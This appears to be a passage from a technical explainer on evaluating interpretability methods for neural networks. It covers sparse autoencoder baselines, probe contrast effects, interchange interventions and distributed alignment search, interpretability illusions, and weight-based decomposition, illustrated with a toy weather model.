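Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best latent detects a concept, such as positive sentiment, where guessing would score 0.50. For causal editing, the researchers copied the values of selected latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. In the main comparison on automated interpretability, a frozen baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90.

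The frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE on sparse probing, and the soft-frozen decoder came closest on causal editing. No baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, but a near-tie on one metric still weakens a good score on that metric as evidence of a match. If an SAE with random directions scores 0.69 on sparse probing, a score of 0.72 is poor evidence that another SAE has found the right directions.

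That result makes some sense, because sparse probing and automated interpretability depend on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of firing patterns, because each latent then responds to a random direction. Even so, about 30% of the latents in the frozen-encoder version scored above 0.7 for interpretability. With tens of thousands of random detectors, some will match a concept by chance.

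Defenders of SAEs can reply that the soft-frozen decoder isn't really random. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a true feature direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, they are almost certainly close to perpendicular. Training could then move the latent to

d = 0.8·r + 0.6·f

This direction is within the 37° limit because its cosine similarity with r is 0.8. Its cosine similarity with f is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 37° of any starting direction is practically zero. That rules out close alignment with most features, but training can still move a direction much closer to a feature than it was at the start. A stricter version of their test weakens this reply. When the directions had to stay within 18° of where they started,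 the largest possible cosine with a feature perpendicular to the starting direction was 0.31, and the causal editing score was still 0.68.

The trained SAEs also usually beat the baselines. Across the SAE types, models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. For the SAEs above, the gap also widened when the probe could use five latents instead of one. With five, the trained SAE scored 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs themselves. A new SAE design that clearly beat all three baselines would have much stronger evidence in its favor.

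### Noise in the scores

A near-tie may also mean that a score is too noisy to reveal a difference. Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times. The causal editing scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the trained SAE and 0.04 for the soft-frozen one. The standard error of the difference is √((0.05² + 0.04²)/3), or about 0.04, so the trained SAE would have needed a lead of roughly 0.08 to pass a significance test. These results therefore can't rule out a modest advantage for the trained SAE.

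*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits the scores in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. It recomputes each score for the same SAE with different random seeds, compares scores with the ground truth on synthetic data, and checks whether scores can distinguish stages of an SAE's training.

Two scores failed more than one of these checks at their usual settings, and the audit recommends against using them. One, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether probes for other concepts still work after the latents for one concept are removed. The other, spurious correlation removal, tests whether latents can be used to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. The most reliable score was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing, but even it did not reliably separate variants of the same SAE design. When one SAE leads another by only 0.01 or 0.02, the difference may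 be due to chance.

### The best of many latents

The latent that best matches temperature in a large dictionary may also do so by chance. Suppose that none of 73,728 latents has anything to do with temperature, and that their strengths are independent and roughly Gaussian. On 200 reports, the best of them would still typically have a correlation of about 0.3 with the thermometer. The simplest remedy is to score the chosen latent on new reports. The analyst can also shuffle the thermometer readings many times and record the best correlation each time, which shows how high a correlation the search finds by chance.

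Often the analyst wants a list of all the latents related to temperature. If none of them were related, testing each at the 1% level would still produce about 737 false matches. *Knockoffs*, which the statisticians Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, can limit the expected share of false matches in such a list. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each latent, create an artificial copy that has the same statistical relations to the other latents, without using the thermometer readings.
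2. Fit one model that predicts temperature from all the latents and all the copies.
3. Give each latent a score W, which is its importance in the model minus the importance of its copy.
4. Keep the latents with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which the estimated share of false matches is acceptable.

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are false, and the estimate is

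(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

If 50 latents score at least 0.2 and 4 score −0.2 or less, the estimated share of false matches is (4 + 1)/50, or 10%. Because the numerator is always at least 1, a list of fewer than ten latents can never meet a 10% limit, so knockoffs aren't suitable for confirming a single temperature latent.

The method also tests whether a latent adds information that the other latents lack. If an SAE has two nearly identical temperature latents, the method may leave both off the list because each makes the other redundant. Good artificial copies are hard to make for latents that are zero most of the time, and the guarantee fails if the copies are poor.

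Random latents from the same SAE are a simpler baseline, particularly for interventions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applies this baseline to a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices imply. In the usual checks on an SAE for this network, five groups of financial concepts recurred across random seeds. Linear probes on the SAE's latents also predicted four market variables, such as the share price index, with an R² between 0.27 and 0.49.

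The researchers then changed one latent at a time, measured how much the forecast moved, and compared this with the effect of changing other latents chosen at random. Only one of the five groups had a larger effect than the random latents. Its latents, which concerned how far an option's agreed price lies from the current market price, had 4.49 times the effect of random ones.

The study concludes that the concepts an SAE encodes and the concepts the network uses are different sets. Another possible explanation is that the network uses some of these variables through many latents, each with a small effect. But without the comparison to random latents, any visible change in the forecast could have been mistaken for confirmation that the network uses the encoded concept.

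### SAEs against supervised probes

An analyst who has enough labels to score a latent can use the same labels to train an ordinary probe on the layer's activations. Comparing the probe with the latent shows whether the SAE has captured the information in those activations. If the probe detects hot days with an F1 of 0.95 and the best latent scores 0.70, the information is in the layer, but the SAE has failed to isolate it. If both score 0.70, the layer may not contain enough information to do better.

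In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary methods on 113 real datasets. They focused on conditions where SAEs might be expected to help: few labels, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. For example, if a latent already represents a concept, a probe on it should need fewer labelled examples than a probe on raw activations. Probes on SAE latents did win on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each dataset did not consistently improve the results.

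SAEs also seemed useful for spotting misleading cues and bad labels in the datasets, but simple methods without SAEs could do much the same. This is a fair test of SAEs as detectors for concepts someone has already named, but it can't measure their main attraction, which is that they may find a variable nobody thought to label.

### What the contrast examples add to a direction

Probes have a weakness of their own, because their directions depend on the examples without the concept as well as those with it. A common way to find a direction for "red" is to average the activation vectors of red objects and subtract the average for other objects. Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions r, g and b for red, green and blue, and every object in the data has exactly one of these colours. The result is

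r − (g + b)/2

This vector is 35° away from r. It gives a reading of 1 for red objects and −0.5 for green and blue ones, so it means "red, and not green, and not blue". A regression has the same problem. In these data, "red" is always equal to 1 − "green" − "blue", so the labels can't distinguish red from the absence of the other two. A regression with a slight penalty on large weights settles on

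⅔·red − ⅓·green − ⅓·blue + ⅓

which fits all three colours perfectly. If the analyst now tests it on a yellow object, and yellow has its own perpendicular direction, the reading is ⅓. The probe treats yellow as a third of the way to red, although the network may not relate the two colours at all.

Other contrast examples give other vectors:

| Red objects compared with | Resulting vector | Cosine with r |
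|---|---|---|
| Green objects | r − g | 0.71 |
| Green and blue objects | r − (g + b)/2 | 0.82 |
| Objects of nine other colours | r minus a ninth of each | 0.95 |
| Colourless objects, if the layer also has a perpendicular direction c for "coloured" | r + c | 0.71 |

Using a wider range of contrast examples shrinks each unwanted part, but every set leaves some. The unwanted parts also affect interventions. Adding r − (g + b)/2 to the activation vector of a blue object strengthens red but also weakens blue. If the model then stops describing the object as blue, an analyst might conclude that colours suppress one another in the network, when in fact blue was subtracted because of the choice of contrast examples.

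A temperature direction built by subtracting winter reports from summer reports will also include long days and the absence of snow. An analyst can build several directions from different contrasts, such as hot against cold days within July and hot against mild days in the desert, and measure the angles between them. The analyst can then test each direction on a kind of report not used to build it, such as hot January days in the southern hemisphere, to see whether it tracks temperature or season.

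## Testing whether the network uses the variable

A direction can beat every baseline, track temperature rather than season, and still have no effect on what the network predicts. Suppose we add a neuron to one layer of the weather model. Its activity follows the temperature exactly, but all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe can now read the temperature perfectly from this layer, although the network's predictions haven't changed. Something similar can happen in real networks when later layers don't use information left by earlier ones. A probe can also read a variable the network doesn't use if that variable is correlated with one the network does use, such as season.

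To find out whether later layers use a direction, an analyst has to change the activation vector along it and see whether the output changes. The simplest change is to set the vector's component along that direction to zero. But zero may itself represent a value of the variable, such as a mild temperature, and later layers may use a second copy of the variable instead. A more informative test replaces the component with one that the network produced for another input.

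### Swapping a value between two inputs

This replacement, called an *interchange intervention*, tests whether the network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that the weather model works out temperature and humidity separately, then uses temperature to choose "hot" or "cold" and humidity to choose "damp" or "dry". As in the first example, temperature lies along t = (0.6, 0.8) and humidity along m = (0.8, −0.6).

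1. Run the network on a *base* report with temperature 2 and humidity 1. The activation vector is (2.0, 1.0), and the output is "hot and damp".
2. Run it on a *source* report with temperature −1 and humidity −2. The vector is (−2.2, 0.4), and the output is "cold and dry".
3. Read the temperature from both vectors with t, which gives 2 and −1.
4. Move the base vector along t by the difference, −3. The result is (2.0, 1.0) − 3 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4), which has temperature −1 and humidity 1.
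5. Let the later layers continue from this vector.
6. Make the same swap in the algorithm, which then gives "cold and damp", and compare.

If the network also outputs "cold and damp", the result supports the hypothesis. An output of "hot and damp" would suggest that later layers don't use the direction, and "cold and dry" would suggest that the swap changed the humidity as well.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap. In an example from *MIB* (2025), which presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the base is 17 + 25, where the ones digits add up to more than nine and the algorithm carries a one. The source is 30 + 47, where it doesn't. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32.

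The choice of pairs affects the score. With randomly chosen sums, the correct answer after the swap should be the same as the original answer about half the time, so a swap that does nothing would have an IIA of about 50%. If every pair is chosen so that the swap should change the answer, a swap that does nothing would have an IIA of zero.

### Learning what to swap

The analyst usually doesn't know the direction in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and others developed, learns it from the swaps themselves. The analyst chooses a layer, a position in the text and a number of dimensions, k. A rotation matrix R then re-expresses each activation vector in new coordinates, and the first k of these are the ones to swap. In the notation used here, the version in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) with one source is

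h′ = R⁻¹ · (first k coordinates of R·h_source, remaining coordinates of R·h_base)

Training starts from a random rotation and adjusts it so that the network's output after each swap moves closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed. With k = 1, the analyst searches for a single direction, such as t in the weather example. The analyst then measures IIA on pairs not used in training.

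DAS needs no labels for the activation vectors, but it is still a supervised method because the algorithm supplies the correct output for every swap. Unlike a probe, which is trained to find a direction that predicts the variable, DAS is trained to find one that controls the output in the way the variable should.

### Reading a variable and changing it

These two aims lead to different directions whenever the stored directions are not perpendicular. Suppose that temperature lies along f₁ = (1, 0) and humidity along f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). With strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is

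h = x₁·f₁ + x₂·f₂ = (x₁ + 0.6x₂, 0.8x₂)

Adding f₁ raises the temperature by 1 and leaves the humidity unchanged, so f₁ is the right vector for changing temperature. But the dot product of h with f₁ is x₁ + 0.6x₂, which includes some humidity. To read temperature alone, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with f₁ and 0 with f₂. That vector is r = (1, −0.75), because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

Adding r to h raises the temperature by 1.56 but also lowers the humidity by 0.94, so r is the wrong vector for changing the temperature. Steering a network with a probe's weights may therefore have side effects even if the probe is perfect. The difference between the average vectors for hot and cold days is a better choice here, since it points along f₁ if average humidity is the same in both groups. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, it may have no vector that reads a given feature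 without interference from the others.

A one-dimensional DAS swap uses the same vector for reading and changing, so in this layer it can't get both right. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences in temperature and humidity between source and base:

| Swap | Change in temperature | Change in humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Read and change along f₁ | Δ₁ + 0.6Δ₂ | 0 |
| Read and change along (0.8, −0.6), which is r scaled to length one | Δ₁ | −0.6Δ₁ |
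| Read with r, change along f₁ | Δ₁ | 0 |

Only the last swap does what the algorithm requires. It needs a general linear map instead of a rotation, and this extra freedom has a drawback.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Swapping the whole activation vector would also turn "hot" into "cold", so a good test must check that other variables keep their values. RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and others, does this with facts about cities. In the version that *MIB* uses, the variables are a city's country, continent and language. The earlier edit that placed Paris in Japan but kept its language was a test of this kind, and SAEs with partly frozen weights did surprisingly well on it. Half the prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one, so swapping the whole vector gets roughly half of them right.

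The benchmark's causal-variable track scores several methods on RAVEL, the carry in two-digit addition and other tasks. It counts only prompts that the network answers correctly without a swap. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues later ran a public competition on the same benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). The table gives IIA in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

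| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 35 (45) |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Selected entries of the vector | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 47 (58) |
| A subspace found by DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) |
| DAS with an added nonlinear step (2025 competition) | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | 53 (65) |

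DAS beat the other original methods, as expected, because it is the only one that builds its features using the algorithm's answers. More surprisingly, SAE latents did no better than the raw entries of the activation vector, even though the researchers used the algorithm to select both.

The competition entry improved results for all three city attributes but not for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that such nonlinear methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the network. The results come from a single team, and a more flexible version of the method did about equally well.

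The carry scores are hard to interpret. A swap with no effect would score about 25%, because the answer must change on all of the pairs in one half of the data and on about half of the pairs in the other. Gemma-2, which splits numbers into single digits, scored at most 44%, and the benchmark's creators regard that as chance. They suggest that the networks may have no carry variable, or may store it nonlinearly. Networks that add with waves, for instance, might not need a carry variable.

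*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with a version of DAS in two checkpoints of a language model. The test used pairs of four-digit sums in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, only 1.6% of swaps worked in one checkpoint and 12.5% in the other. The scores were also low on the problems used to choose the intervention, so overfitting isn't the main explanation. The network may still represent a carry that this type of map didn't find at the places tested.

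### A supervised dictionary for one task

Testing one variable at a time doesn't show whether a full set of features can describe a computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda tried to build such a set in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025). They used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work by Wang and others had found that the network detects the repeated name and its position, then copies the other name.

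The researchers therefore described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Each value of an attribute gets a vector, which is the average activation over sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. For the correct name,

u(Mary) = mean(h when the answer is Mary) − mean(h)

Each activation vector is reconstructed as the overall average plus three dictionary vectors, one per attribute. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, the researchers added u(Anna) − u(Mary) to the activation vector. They compared the network's next word with the one it produced when they inserted the actual activation from the sentence containing Anna. They also trained probes to check that the edit changed the intended attribute and preserved the other two. The edits generally passed both tests, so the dictionary could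 serve as a standard for SAEs.

An SAE might divide the task differently, so Makelov and colleagues didn't require one latent per attribute. They allowed up to two changes, such as removing one latent and adding another, and looked for the changes that brought the vector closest to its target. But if an SAE had a separate latent for every combination of names and order, replacing one latent could make any edit while overwriting the entire sentence. To detect this, they also measured how much of the original reconstruction the edit removed.

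Among SAEs trained on sentences from the task, TopK and gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, but standard SAEs did much worse. (Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.) Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse still, as did SAEs whose decoder directions were frozen at their random starting values. An SAE can therefore provide usable controls for a narrow task, although here the researchers had to know the right attributes beforehand, and all the sentences followed a few templates.

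### Swaps that work through an unused pathway

A swap can produce the predicted output even when the network doesn't normally use the direction. Suppose the first entry of a layer's activation vector is −1 on cold days and 1 on hot days, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second entry, and a positive value there would make the network output "hot", but this entry is always zero in normal text. The network normally gets its information about temperature from somewhere else.

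Take a cold base, (−1, 0), and a hot source, (1, 0). Swapping the first entry changes nothing in the output, and neither does swapping the second, since both reports have a zero there. Now swap along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The readings differ by 1.41, so the base vector becomes

(−1, 0) + 1.41 · (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now positive, so the network writes "hot". The swap changed the output through the second entry because of a difference in the first, although nothing in the network connects the two entries.

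Makelov and others described this *interpretability illusion* in 2024. They called the second direction dormant and argued that such a swap is unfaithful because it relies on a part of activation space that has no effect on the output. Wu and others replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly in that space. For example, suppose the network stores temperature along (0.6, 0.8) and later layers read only the second entry. A swap along this direction also changes the first entry, which later layers ignore, but the variable is still genuine.

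In these two small examples, we can tell the genuine variable from the illusion by swapping only the part that later layers read. This swap still changes the output for the genuine variable, because the second entry differs between the two reports, but it has no effect for the illusion, because that entry is zero in both.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a broader version of the problem that doesn't require a dormant direction. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the network uses another to control an unrelated output. A linear map can read from the first and write to the second, as in the last row of the earlier table of swaps. Suppose hot and cold days have values of 1 and −1 along the first direction. The difference between base and source is then 2 or −2 when one day is hot and the other cold, and 0 when they match. The map only has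 to multiply this difference by a number large enough to push the output across a boundary.

A suitable linear map provably exists if the readings within each group are close enough together compared with the gap between the groups. Otherwise, swapping between two hot days could also change the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

They tested this on a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. Their maps rotated the activation vector and then applied a general linear map to just two dimensions. In a Pythia model with about one billion parameters, swapping a value in this plane made the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural.

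The same kind of map succeeded on the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed, but this success was also misleading. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction in the plane, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. In subject-verb agreement in number, which is a genuine case, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the correct outputs. Removing the carry plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that addition doesn't depend on the plane.

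Sutter, Yao and colleagues also used the carry reading to change answers by amounts other than ten. An analyst can run the same kind of control on the weather model by trying to make temperature determine something unrelated, such as whether the next verb is plural. If that works, the method's success with "hot" and "cold" is much weaker evidence that the model uses temperature.

### When the map is too flexible

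Linear maps can miss a variable that the network stores in a nonlinear form. But allowing any map makes the test almost meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly general assumptions, there is a map that perfectly aligns any given algorithm for a task with any given network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every input produces a different activation vector and that, at each layer, every possible output has some vector that produces it.

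The vector then uniquely identifies the input. A flexible enough map can identify both inputs from their vectors, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose an activation vector that leads to that output. The map carries out the algorithm, so the network only has to be able to produce the answer.

The problem also arises in practice. On the task of deciding whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, flexible maps reached an IIA above 80% in small networks with random weights. The maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised Pythia language models for an algorithm that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They also aligned this algorithm with trained Pythia models too small to have learned the task.

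The choice of map can change the conclusion about where a variable is. In a trained three-layer network, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, as earlier work had found. With nonlinear maps, the difference disappeared.

A linear map may miss a real variable, while an unrestricted one can find a variable that the network doesn't have. Researchers have found clearly nonlinear codes in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. For large pretrained language models, though, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known nonlinear representation that had passed such a causal test. Circles for weekdays don't count as nonlinear, because they lie in a two-dimensional linear subspace.

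Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect that the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they recommend weighing the map's complexity against its accuracy, an idea they adapt from older debates about probes. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA only once the model had learned the task, while a complex map did so at every stage of training. They find this encouraging for linear maps but can't justify the intuition formally. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps can also learn part of the task.

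Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs that differ from the training data. The learned nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences, so it had probably memorised the training names. This test might not detect a linear map that connects two unrelated directions, because those directions may also exist for new inputs.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. A similar limit on the maps used in swaps would make it harder to amplify a weak difference in one direction into a large change in another. It wouldn't rule out every spurious match, because it would still allow rotations, which don't lengthen vectors.

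### Do interventions identify the network's own features?

Some researchers think interventions largely solve the problem of features that describe the activations but not the model, because changing a direction should have the predicted effect only if the network uses that direction. On this view, an analyst can keep extracting features from one layer at a time and discard those that fail this test. The test results would also help improve the extraction methods.

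Their critics reply that passing the test doesn't identify a unique direction. Suppose the network stores temperature along f, with strength −1 on cold days and 1 on hot days, and writes "hot" whenever the strength is positive. An analyst swaps along another direction d, at an angle θ to f. The base moves along d by 2·cos θ, and a fraction cos θ of that movement lies along f. Starting from a cold day, the new strength is

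−1 + 2·cos²θ

At 30° this is 0.5, so the network writes "hot". Any direction less than 45° from f has an IIA of 100%. Measuring probabilities instead of the chosen word would show that the effect is too small, but only if the analyst already knew how large it should be.

Isolation tests can narrow the range. If d leans towards humidity, the swap will also disturb "damp" and "dry". If it leans towards something the network ignores, the swap may have no side effect. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between network and algorithm doesn't establish where each variable is. To locate the variables, the analyst must also assign each one its own separate part of the network.

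The two groups disagree partly about what counts as success. The first group is satisfied if an SAE finds concepts that people understand, even if the analyst has to work out the effect of "red" from latents such as "red square". The critics argue that working out this effect is the real task, and that if it requires information from later layers, the method should use that information from the start.

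The critics are right that a successful swap can't single out a direction, but an intervention can still rule out a direction that has no effect. A small error in the direction's angle won't matter for many practical claims. Such an error matters more for a monitor, which needs a clean reading, than for an edit that only has to change "hot" to "cold".

### Using later layers or the weights

Several methods use information that a single layer's activations lack. An *end-to-end SAE* is trained so that its reconstruction preserves the network's output rather than the activation vector. For example, in the three-neuron network that approximates x², the activation vector at x = 3 is (3, 2, 1), but the next layer uses only the component along (1, 2, 2).

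An SAE with a single latent along (1, 2, 2)/3 gives this vector a strength of (3 + 4 + 2)/3 = 3 and rebuilds it as (1, 2, 2). This is a poor copy of (3, 2, 1), but the output is still 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The same latent preserves the output for every x. It also needs the smallest strength of any direction of length one, so a penalty on strengths favours it. End-to-end training therefore pushes the SAE towards the feature that the network uses, while ordinary training would also push it to reconstruct the irrelevant parts of the vector. In a deeper network, though, the reconstruction might preserve the output by sending information along an unusual route through later layers.

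A *transcoder* predicts a layer's output from its input, using a few active latents from a large set. *Crosscoders* find one set of latents for several layers. Both methods take account of more of the network's computation, but they may not find the right features. For example, on the x² network, a transcoder with ReLU latents could reproduce the three neurons and have no single latent for x².

Transcoders and crosscoders can also return structure that the network never uses, such as position along a curve in the data. If a layer only rotates the plane that contains the curve, a transcoder can still divide the curve into short segments and map each segment to its rotated version. Using several layers also does not by itself favour separate latents for "blue" and "square" over a single latent for "blue square".

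*Parameter decomposition* goes further and splits up the weights. It looks for simple parts that add up to the network's weights, such that only a few are needed for any one input. Take a layer that writes temperature and humidity along the earlier directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its weight matrix has these two directions as its columns, and it splits into

[1, 0.6; 0, 0.8] = [1, 0; 0, 0] + [0, 0.6; 0, 0.8]

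where a semicolon separates the rows. If humidity is zero, the first part alone gives the correct activation vector, and if temperature is zero, the second part does. The split recovers both known directions, even though they aren't perpendicular. But if temperature and humidity always occur together, every input needs both parts, and how often each part is needed no longer favours this split over a single combined part.

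The approach is attractive because the weights contain everything the network can compute and no regularities of the data that the network failed to learn. But a layer has far more weights than activations, which makes the search harder. Researchers who have trained related methods, which reward sparse effects on later layers, describe them as brittle and sensitive to their settings. The parts also don't come with labels, so to call one of them "temperature", an analyst still has to run the network on weather reports and see when its output depends on that part.
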